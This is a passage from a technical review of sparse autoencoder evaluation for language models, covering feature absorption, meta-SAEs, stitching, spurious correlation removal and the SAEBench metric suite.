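The researchers compute directions for the repeated name and the order in the same way. They approximate any activation by adding one direction for each attribute to the overall average, so three features are active. To change Mary to Anna, they subtract Mary's direction and add Anna's. They then check whether the model predicts the same next word as it does when they insert the activation from a sentence that contains Anna. In the May 2024 preprint, the predictions matched more than 80% of the time for edits with the supervised directions.

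For SAEs, an algorithm removes and adds a limited number of latents to bring the activation as close as possible to the reference. No latent has to represent a single attribute, so an SAE can pass the test with a different but equally useful decomposition. This flexibility matters because the latents did not correspond neatly to names. One responded to 23 names, about half of which begin with E.

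An SAE could also pass by brute force. With about 100,000 latents, it could have one for every combination of the two names and their order. It would then represent any sentence with a single latent, and swapping that latent would make any edit, but only by replacing all three attributes at once. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The share of latent $i$, with strength $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, is

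$$w_i = \frac{f_i\,d_i \cdot (\hat{x}-b_{dec})}{\|\hat{x}-b_{dec}\|_2^2}$$

and the shares add up to 1. The single composite has a share of 1, while each of three perpendicular directions of equal strength has a share of a third. The composite has the best possible L0 and reconstruction, so this is a test that can penalise what the frontier rewards.

### Better control with newer designs

The May 2024 preprint tested only standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, and its conclusion was negative. SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order attribute and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they needed more edits than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These SAEs controlled the attributes about as well as SAEs trained on the task whose decoder directions were random and frozen during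 training.

Makelov and colleagues added Gated and TopK SAEs in the version of their paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When edits could change only two latents, the number of features a supervised edit changes, both newer designs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, and TopK did especially well. Standard SAEs still gave markedly worse control, even though replacing the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions largely preserved its performance on the task.

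This is evidence in favour of the frontier. Researchers had introduced both designs because they had better frontier results, and both turned out to be better at something that neither their training nor the frontier measures. Shrinkage could be the reason. If an L1 penalty makes a latent fire at half its proper strength, removing the latent removes only half of the attribute, and the other half stays in the reconstruction error. Correcting the strengths would then improve both reconstruction and control. Sparsity alone is a less likely explanation, because the team also trained standard SAEs with only three or four active latents.

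However, this result applies to a narrow setting. The successful SAEs were trained only on sentences of this type, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, the number of attributes in the task. Nobody knows the right number for general text. The team also tested TopK SAEs trained on general data, for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The task was to change an animal or a sport mentioned earlier in the text. Editing up to eight latents had a smaller effect than the supervised directions.

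The standard design did work on a task about completing a range of years. Exchanging two latents of a standard SAE gave the same prediction as the reference 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. Among SAEs trained on web text, those with a lower L0 generally did better on the names task even when their loss recovered on web text was worse, so sparsity was a better guide to performance on that task than loss recovered.

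### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also found two faults in the latents for this task. One, which they call feature occlusion, appeared in an attention head in layer 10. The head's activations contain both the indirect object's name and the repeated name, and deleting either one changes the model's preference between the names by about the same amount. But the SAEs found latents for many of the indirect objects and very few of the repeated names.

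The SAEs ranged in width from 1,024 to 8,192, and their sparsity penalties varied by a factor of 100. They were trained on 100,000 sentences, more than the number of possible combinations of names and order. At the best settings, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects but only 10% of the repeated names.

The supervised directions for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for repeated names. To test whether this mattered, the team subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object directions from the activations and trained new SAEs. As the fraction grew, the SAEs found fewer indirect objects and more repeated names. Squared error could explain this, because omitting a direction of length $\ell$ adds about $\ell^2$ to the error. Omitting a direction that is 10% longer therefore adds about 21% more error, even if both directions are equally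 important to the model's computation. Differences in length alone also produced occlusion in artificial data, but only when a match required a high F1, so length may not account for the whole effect.

The order of the names has only two values, so two latents would be enough to represent it. The SAEs instead split it among ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small set of sentences with no apparent meaning in common. This over-splitting was not caused by overfitting alone, because SAEs trained from different starting points or on different data learned similar latents more often than chance would predict.

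A calculation by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data suggests that over-splitting can lower the training loss. The data form two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with $\|\mu\| = 2$, with random noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The natural SAE has two latents, one pointing to each centre. The average squared length of a point is $4 + 100 = 104$, and latents along a single line cannot reconstruct the noise in the other 99 dimensions, so the average squared error is at least 99. An SAE with 1,000 randomly placed latents can reconstruct some of that noise, and it had a lower total loss than the best two-latent SAE at every sparsity penalty they examined. They caution that over-splitting is not necessarily a failure, since a binary attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations.

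### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues used a simpler task to look for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They prompted it with a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. Every word was a single token. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained 26 linear probes to predict its first letter, keeping 20% of the words for testing. They applied the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and, for each letter, chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

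No SAE matched the probes. At a low L0, the chosen latents rarely fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. At a high L0, they caught more of the right words but also fired on wrong ones. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differs between letters. For a rare letter such as Z, the lowest L0 they tested was best.

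For example, in one SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

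To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so the model's output stayed normal until they removed a latent. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, and no other removal lowered it by as much as 0.5.

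Latent 1085 might have had this effect through some other part of its direction. The team therefore repeated the test after taking the probe direction $p$ out of the latent's decoder direction $d$, with $p$ scaled to length one:

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

Removing what was left of the latent no longer had a significant effect. The probe direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with $d$, so it makes up only $0.12^2$, or 1.4%, of the squared length of $d$, but nearly all of the latent's influence on the spelling came from that part. The texts on which latent 1085 fires make it look like a detector for the word "short" and give little reason to suspect that it also carries the first letter.

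These gaps could matter to anyone who edits a model through its latents. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a random other letter. At layers 7 to 9, edits with the best SAEs often made the model give the new letter, but the effect varied widely around the average, from a complete change for some words to none for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the main latent does nothing for a word when another latent represents its first letter. The researchers did not test whether absorption was the cause.

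### Counting absorption

A count of absorption has to exclude harmless feature splitting. In one SAE, one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and both are easy to find. Chanin and colleagues therefore identify a letter's main latents by starting with the one that best predicts the letter and adding others one by one, as long as each raises the F1 of a small classifier by more than 0.03.

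They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of removing every active latent, using a method based on gradients to save computation. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is

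$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 500 words that start with S. The main latents do not activate on 60 of them (12%), and 40 of those 60 meet both conditions, so the absorption rate is 40 out of 500, or 8%.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report similar results with an F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, a similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05, and a lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The word "short" passes easily, with a similarity of 0.12 and a lead of more than 5.

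The F1 threshold for separating splitting from absorption is nevertheless somewhat arbitrary. If the main latents fire on 80% of the right words and no wrong ones, their F1 is 0.89. A new latent has to fire on another 5% of the right words to raise this by 0.03. A latent for a single word can never do that, so it counts as a possible absorber however clearly it represents its word. This is reasonable for someone who wants a detector for the letter, because finding hundreds of single-word latents is much harder than finding two latents.

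Chanin and colleagues found absorption not only in the Gemma Scope SAEs but also in standard SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs for the Llama model. The rate varied widely between letters and had no clear pattern across layers, but it rose as SAEs became wider and sparser. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend for ReLU and TopK SAEs at three widths.

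Widening an SAE can therefore improve its sparsity-reconstruction frontier while its letter latents develop more gaps. Wider SAEs had better latents in the board-game tests, but those tests used a different kind of concept. Most of the board statements are specific, and an SAE with more latents has room for more of them. "Starts with S" is a general feature that thousands of words imply, and each extra latent for one of those words could absorb it.

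Changing the settings reduced absorption but never removed it. A higher L0 lowers the absorption rate but makes the letter latents fire on more wrong words. A narrower SAE has fewer latents for single words but more hedging. Absorption still lowers the training loss at any setting. The best L0 also differs by letter, so no single value could suit all 26.

Recall can be low without absorption. In the ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other latent absorbed the words they missed. These SAEs had no latent for the letter. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that an SAE has no latent for a concept, so the rate needs to be read together with recall.

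The original rate is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where two latents share the absorbed direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Removing a latent at the word then has little effect, so the measured rate would be close to zero even if the main latents had the same gaps. Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the removal test with the share of the probe direction that a latent supplies, which works at any layer, and *SAEBench* later adopted a score of this kind. Unlike the removal test, such a score does not show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

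The greatest limitation of this evidence is that it all comes from one spelling task. Every word has exactly one first letter, so the hierarchy is perfect, and each letter covers hundreds or thousands of words. Most concepts people want to detect, such as deception, are more loosely connected to more specific ones, and absorption may be weaker for them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts in GPT-2. It counts absorption as full when the main latents are inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction.

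## Taking latents apart to see whether they are composites

Tests with labels can only find faults in concepts that somebody thought to label, but researchers can also look for composite latents without labels. If a latent stands for "blue square", its decoder direction should be close to the sum of a direction for blue and a direction for square. Bussmann, Pearce, Leask and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, searched for such sums automatically with a second SAE, called a meta-SAE.

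### An SAE trained on another SAE's decoder

A meta-SAE learns from the decoder directions of another SAE instead of from activations, so neither text nor the language model plays any part in its training. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the meta-SAE approximates it as

$$d_i \approx \sum_j a_{ij}\,m_j + b$$

where the $m_j$ are the directions of the meta-SAE's own components, called meta-latents, and most of the strengths $a_{ij}$ are zero.

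The first SAE had 49,152 latents and came from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, so the meta-SAE was trained on 49,152 decoder directions of 768 numbers each. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per latent. In the version that Leask and colleagues published in 2025, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. This would be impossible if the directions were unrelated, because the best four of 2,304 random directions explain only about 5% of another random direction in 768 dimensions, though training would raise that somewhat. The latents therefore share a lot of structure, but the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained.

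The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds its direction from six meta-latents:

| The meta-latent responds to | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

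If these six directions are perpendicular and have length one, they account for about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction, because the squares of their strengths add up to 0.37. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that the six directions don't fully capture Einstein. The remainder may be unique to Einstein, or it may be decomposable too.

Another meta-SAE, trained on the latents of eight SAEs of different widths, suggests that feature splitting can produce latents that combine the original feature with others. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for "talk" had only one active meta-latent, for speaking. In the next wider SAE, seven latents replaced it. All seven had the speaking meta-latent, and most also had others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for commands at the start of a sentence. This fits Till's account, in which wider SAEs have room for more combinations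 of the same features. However, latents that resemble those in narrow SAEs appeared several times in the training data, which made the meta-SAE more likely to learn separate meta-latents for them.

### Are the parts meaningful?

Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. They used it to generate an explanation of each latent from texts on which the latent fired, then an explanation of each meta-latent from the latents whose decompositions included it. They then gave the model only the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and had it pick that latent's explanation out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance.

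The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic was often enough to identify the right one. The model had also written each meta-latent's explanation from a group of latents that included the correct answer. The result shows that the decompositions carry information about a latent's meaning, but it is weak evidence that they consist of the right parts.

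If wide SAEs combine what narrow ones represent separately, the meta-latents should resemble the latents of a narrow SAE. Many closely resembled latents in a 3,072-latent SAE trained on activations in the usual way. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with those of the most similar narrow latents and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. But the two sets of latents grouped the wide latents less similarly. When the researchers linked wide latents that shared a meta-latent, then separately linked those that resembled the same narrow latent, only about 29% of the links were the same.

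They also tried editing what GPT-2 says about cities. The wide SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and swapping them gives Tokyo the country, language, continent and currency of Paris. When they exchanged only some of the meta-latents, the model said that people in Tokyo speak French and use the euro, but still placed the city in Japan and Asia. This is better evidence than the other tests because it involves the model's behaviour, but it is a small case study. The researchers tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents and achieved four of the 15 possible sets of changes. No combination changed the country without also changing the language and currency. One of the edits that moved Tokyo to France worked by adding a meta-latent for the letters "us", which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

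### Moving latents from a wide SAE to a narrow one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They used meta-SAEs to test whether latents are atomic, meaning that they don't divide into smaller units. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. This method, called stitching, first appeared in the July 2024 post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

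Suppose the narrow SAE leaves an error $r = x - \hat{x}$, and the inserted latent fires with strength $a$ along a direction $d$ of length one. The squared error then changes by

$$\|r - a\,d\|_2^2 - \|r\|_2^2 = a^2 - 2a\,(r \cdot d)$$

This is negative only if $r \cdot d$ exceeds $a/2$, meaning that more than half of what the latent adds was missing from the reconstruction.

The researchers sorted the wide SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrow SAE. They called latents below 0.7 novel and the others reconstruction latents. Inserting latents one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768 gave these results:

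| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the error | 628 | 281 |
| Raised the error | 29 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents added information. For example, one fires on "make sure". The narrow SAE has no similar latent, and its error is unusually high wherever this one fires. The narrow SAE is therefore incomplete. The reconstruction latents are more mixed, since almost a third of them also lowered the error.

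The 0.7 threshold is only a rough guide to whether a latent captures something new. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it counts as novel even if the narrow SAE already has a latent for each feature.

Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold. Other SAEs may not agree as closely, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs can differ even with identical training data, possibly because some of a model's features are not single directions and SAEs with different starting points approximate them differently.

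The researchers next swapped the reconstruction latents for the narrow latents they resemble. Most individual swaps raised the error, but nearly all lowered L0. By adding the novel latents and then making the swaps, the researchers could move gradually from one SAE to the other. This also worked for two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, at a threshold of 0.4. Some of the swapped latents resembled several narrow latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

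### What a wider SAE's better score consists of

The GPT-2 SAEs show how much width improves the usual scores:

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |

The last two SAEs have the same L0, but the wider one has a 36% lower error. Stitching suggests that such an improvement comes partly from novel latents, which add information, and partly from swaps, which mostly reduce L0 by dividing up existing information differently. Inserting all 657 novel latents into the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap to the next SAE, but also raised L0. Additions and swaps both count as improvements on a frontier plot, although dividing the same information into more specific latents may bring a researcher no closer to the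 model's features.

The 2024 post also describes Frankenstein SAEs, which are built mainly from the first source by collecting novel latents from SAEs of increasing width and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But L0 was much higher. A Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents used 110 per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. A commenter therefore recommended comparing such SAEs on the frontier of error against L0. The post argues that Frankenstein latents may still be easier to interpret than those of an ordinary SAE with the same L0, but it does not test this.

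Leask and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 SAEs on tasks with labelled concepts. Reconstruction error fell each time the width doubled, but classifiers that used a single latent did not steadily improve, and the best width depended on the data set. Wider SAEs were generally worse for removing one concept without disturbing others. So the reconstruction score was a poor guide to the best width for these tasks. Comparing designs at the same width avoids this problem, unless one design forms more composites than another.

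### Does a decomposition prove that a latent is a composite?

A direction can be written as a sum of others and still be at least as basic as they are. In the colour-shape example, adding the directions for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" gives a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to "blue". A meta-SAE could therefore describe "blue" as mostly a sum of these composites. We cannot tell from the decoder directions which description matches the model's computation.

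A commenter on the meta-SAE post similarly objected that even an ideal SAE might have a smaller, imperfect meta-SAE if the meta-SAE could ignore rare cases with little effect on its performance. One of the post's authors replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its latents, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was unsure whether such an SAE is possible or desirable. The disagreement depends on whether true features can have related directions. If apples and pears share a "fruit" direction in the model, a correct SAE will have latents that a meta-SAE can partly decompose.

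A commenter on the stitching post suggested a good test case, the days of the week. Some models appear to arrange them in a circle, which takes up only two dimensions. A meta-SAE could therefore rebuild all seven directions from a few shared ones, even though Tuesday is not a combination of other concepts in the way that a blue square is. The commenter proposed checking whether the latents that replace a split latent tend to activate together. If they do, they may represent different mixtures within one space, as red, green and blue do for colours; otherwise, they are more likely to be separate alternatives.

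Meta-SAE training also rewards sparsity, so meta-latents may themselves be composites. A meta-SAE with as many meta-latents as the original SAE has latents could simply copy them, so the choice of size matters. Every latent counts equally in training, however often it fires in text. Another commenter expected this to produce finer meta-latents for rare concepts and coarser ones for common concepts. Bussmann and colleagues think meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than the original latents, but they do not claim to have found the model's basic units.

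A composite latent can also be the right unit for some tasks. Someone who wants to know when a model is processing references to Einstein needs the Einstein latent rather than six meta-latents. Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs "may still be useful tools" and advise researchers to try several widths for each task.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) still defends the idea of atomic features. It predicts that if they exist, SAEs of increasing size should recover a growing set of stable features. SAEs trained on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors, did so. This is evidence against the view that each width divides the activations in its own way. It does not rule out composites, because a common combination of features could lower the loss at many widths and so be just as stable.

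### Decomposability as a score and a training target

Several later papers use the variance a meta-SAE explains as a measure of quality, where lower is better. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained meta-SAEs a quarter as wide as the original SAEs, with four active meta-latents. For SAEs with 36,864 latents, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of a BatchTopK SAE and 42% for a Matryoshka SAE. This share rose with SAE width for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka.

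Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, made similarity between latents part of the training loss. They randomly divide the latents into blocks of 8,192 and penalise each latent for its closest neighbour in the block:

$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

This resembles the remedy that Till proposed. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, the designs compared as follows:

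| Design | Variance explained in activations | Variance explained by meta-SAE | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

BatchTopK has the best reconstruction, but its latents are much easier to decompose than those of Matryoshka or OrtSAE. Reconstruction and decomposability do not always conflict, since ReLU has the worst reconstruction and the most decomposable latents. On Llama 3 8B, however, BatchTopK reconstructed better than ReLU but had more decomposable latents.

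OrtSAE's low decomposability is unsurprising, because its penalty pushes directions apart and a small meta-SAE cannot rebuild directions that have little in common. Even random directions would score extremely well on this test. The tests that the penalty does not target are therefore more informative. On those, OrtSAE had less absorption than BatchTopK and was better at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, but the two were about equal on sparse probing, editing facts and automated interpretability.

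Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the SAE and its meta-SAE together, so that the SAE learns directions the meta-SAE cannot easily rebuild. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's version of direction $d_i$, the penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and unit-length directions, the penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0.61 if half of the squared length is missing, and 0.37 if all of it is missing.

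On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, at the same L0. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, so the change would look worse on a frontier plot. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher on interpretability than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. The strongest penalty increased the correlations and raised the error by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that it forced apart directions that were related for good reason. Results on Gemma 2 9B were less conclusive because the SAEs in the main comparison had not finished training.

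Levinson's examples also differ from the Einstein case. In one, an ordinary latent fired on both meanings of "too", "excessively" and "also", and the new SAE had a latent for each. This split separates two uses of a word, whereas the Einstein latent combines properties that always occur together. The split did not improve the interpretability score here either. The original latent scored 0.727, and the two new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174.

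The 2026 audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves out scores for absorption and "meta structure" because those scores are meant to diagnose specific failures, not to measure general quality.

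## Comparing designs on a suite of tasks

Each test described so far checks for one kind of fault, and a design can pass one test while failing another. Researchers choosing between designs therefore began to run several tests on the same SAEs. This let them see whether the design with the best sparsity-reconstruction frontier also did best on the tasks.

### Three measures beside the frontier

When Gao and colleagues introduced the TopK SAE in June 2024, they reported three new measures of the latents themselves.

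Probe loss measures whether an SAE has latents for concepts that people expect a model to represent. The team collected 61 data sets with yes-or-no labels, for concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each data set they fitted a separate classifier to every latent and kept the lowest loss that any single latent achieved:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

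Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the SAE sets weak latents to zero, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The measure takes little compute, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is noisy and relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Explainability measures whether a simple rule predicts when a latent fires. Earlier automated scores mostly rewarded recall. If a latent fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "fires on stop" covers all of its cases and scores well, although it is wrong about most uses of the word. To measure precision too, the team used a program that builds explanations from short token patterns. It takes a text on which the latent fires, cuts it to the shortest ending that still triggers the latent at half strength or more, and substitutes wildcards for tokens that make no difference.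 The patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision.

Ablation sparsity measures how many of the model's outputs a latent affects. The researchers set one latent to zero and recorded the change in the model's score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, at 16 positions in the text. If $v$ is the list of all these changes, the measure is

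$$\frac{1}{16V}\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2$$

If a tenth of the entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the score is 10%. SAE latents in GPT-2 small scored 10% to 14%, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored 60%.

Wider SAEs generally did better on all three measures. A higher L0 improved probe loss and ablation sparsity up to a point, but made the latents harder to explain with token patterns, so the best L0 depended on the measure.

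### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents are useful for a practical task. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not distinguish profession from gender, and the classifier could reach perfect accuracy by using gender alone.

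The team then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, and found that it had mostly learned gender. To correct it, they found the 67 latents with the most influence on its answers, read texts on which each one fired, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They then set those 55 to zero. They call this method SHIFT.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
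|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the classifier's lowest profession accuracy across the four groups, one of which is male nurses. A gender accuracy of 50% means the answers reveal nothing about gender. Marks and colleagues had to use gender labels to pick the 55 neurons because almost none of the neurons made sense to a reader. Removing those 55 still worked less well than removing latents chosen by hand.

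Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a measure of SAE quality, which they call spurious correlation removal (SCR). A person can't read latents for hundreds of SAEs, so they chose the latents automatically. They train a second classifier to detect gender, with weights $w$, and give each latent the score

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-})$$

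where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\bar{f}_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar{f}_i^{\,-}$ are its average strengths on biographies of women and of men. A latent that fires equally on both gets a score of zero, however strongly it points along $w$. The researchers set the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero and test the original biased classifier again. If $A$ stands for its accuracy on profession,

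$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{after} - A_{before}}{A_{balanced} - A_{before}}$$

where $A_{balanced}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

With the best SAE for Pythia-70M, profession accuracy rose from 72% to 91% and gender accuracy fell from 77% to 52%. If $A_{balanced}$ is 93%, as in Marks and colleagues' experiment, the score is $(0.91-0.72)/(0.93-0.72)$, or 0.90.

These accuracies also show how the classifier changed. In half of the balanced set, gender and profession give the same answer. In the other half they conflict, as for a female professor, and every answer matches exactly one of the two labels, so the two accuracies can't add up to more than 150%. Before the removal they added up to 149%, so the classifier was right on about 99% of the biographies without a conflict and followed profession in about 45% of those with one. After the latents were removed, it was right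 on 93% of the biographies without a conflict, a small loss, but followed profession in 89% of those with one.

SCR can penalise both composite latents and absorption. If an SAE has a latent for "female nurse" instead of separate latents for "female" and "nurse", removing it also removes information about profession. If many specific latents have absorbed parts of "female", removing the general latent leaves much of the gender information in place.

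The newer designs did well on this task. In Marks and colleagues' setting, a single TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, while the original method needed 16 standard SAEs at different points in the model to reach 88%. In Gemma 2 2B, the classifiers relied more on profession than on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession to improve gender accuracy. This reversal doesn't matter for comparing SAEs, because the task is still to remove one concept and keep the other. They also tried using a language model to discard latents that looked unrelated to the concept. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and later versions of the test left it out.

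### The eight metrics of SAEBench

SAEBench combined SCR with seven other metrics. Its developers released a test version in December 2024 and a revised one, with a paper, in March 2025. Karvonen and colleagues sort the metrics by the ability that each is meant to measure:

| Ability | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability |
| Detecting concepts | Sparse probing, absorption |
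| Separating concepts | Unlearning, SCR, targeted probe perturbation, RAVEL |

Loss recovered is the usual score, with zeros as the baseline. For automated interpretability, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so for a latent that rarely fires, always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time.

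Sparse probing resembles Gao and colleagues' probe loss. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets, which cover professions, product reviews, spoken languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the researchers average each latent's strength over each text, pick the one latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a classifier on it. They repeat this with two and five latents.

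The unlearning metric measures whether researchers can use latents to remove dangerous biology knowledge from the model. They pick latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and set those latents to a negative value whenever they fire. The score is the lowest accuracy they can reach on questions about dangerous biology while the model keeps at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one of the existing tests of this kind, so the metric covers a single topic.

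Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends SCR to data in which no two labels are correlated. The researchers train one classifier per class, for example for accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. They then remove the latents most relevant to class $i$ and measure the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$. If $A_j$ is its accuracy before the removal and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy afterwards, the score is

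$$S_{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

(The published formula has the opposite signs, which would make good results negative, but the paper treats higher scores as better.) Suppose that removing the latents for each profession lowers the accuracy of that profession's classifier by 25 percentage points and the accuracy of the others by 2. The score is then 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. An SAE scores low if the chosen latents miss part of the concept, because that concept's classifier then keeps working, or if they also contain parts of other concepts, because removing them then lowers the other classifiers' accuracy.

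For both SCR and TPP, SAEBench sets between 5 and 500 latents to zero and reports results mainly for 20, few enough for a person to inspect. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a stricter test than steering. Steering can change a model's behaviour by pushing a few latents hard, even if the concept is spread over many, but setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the researchers have found all of its latents.

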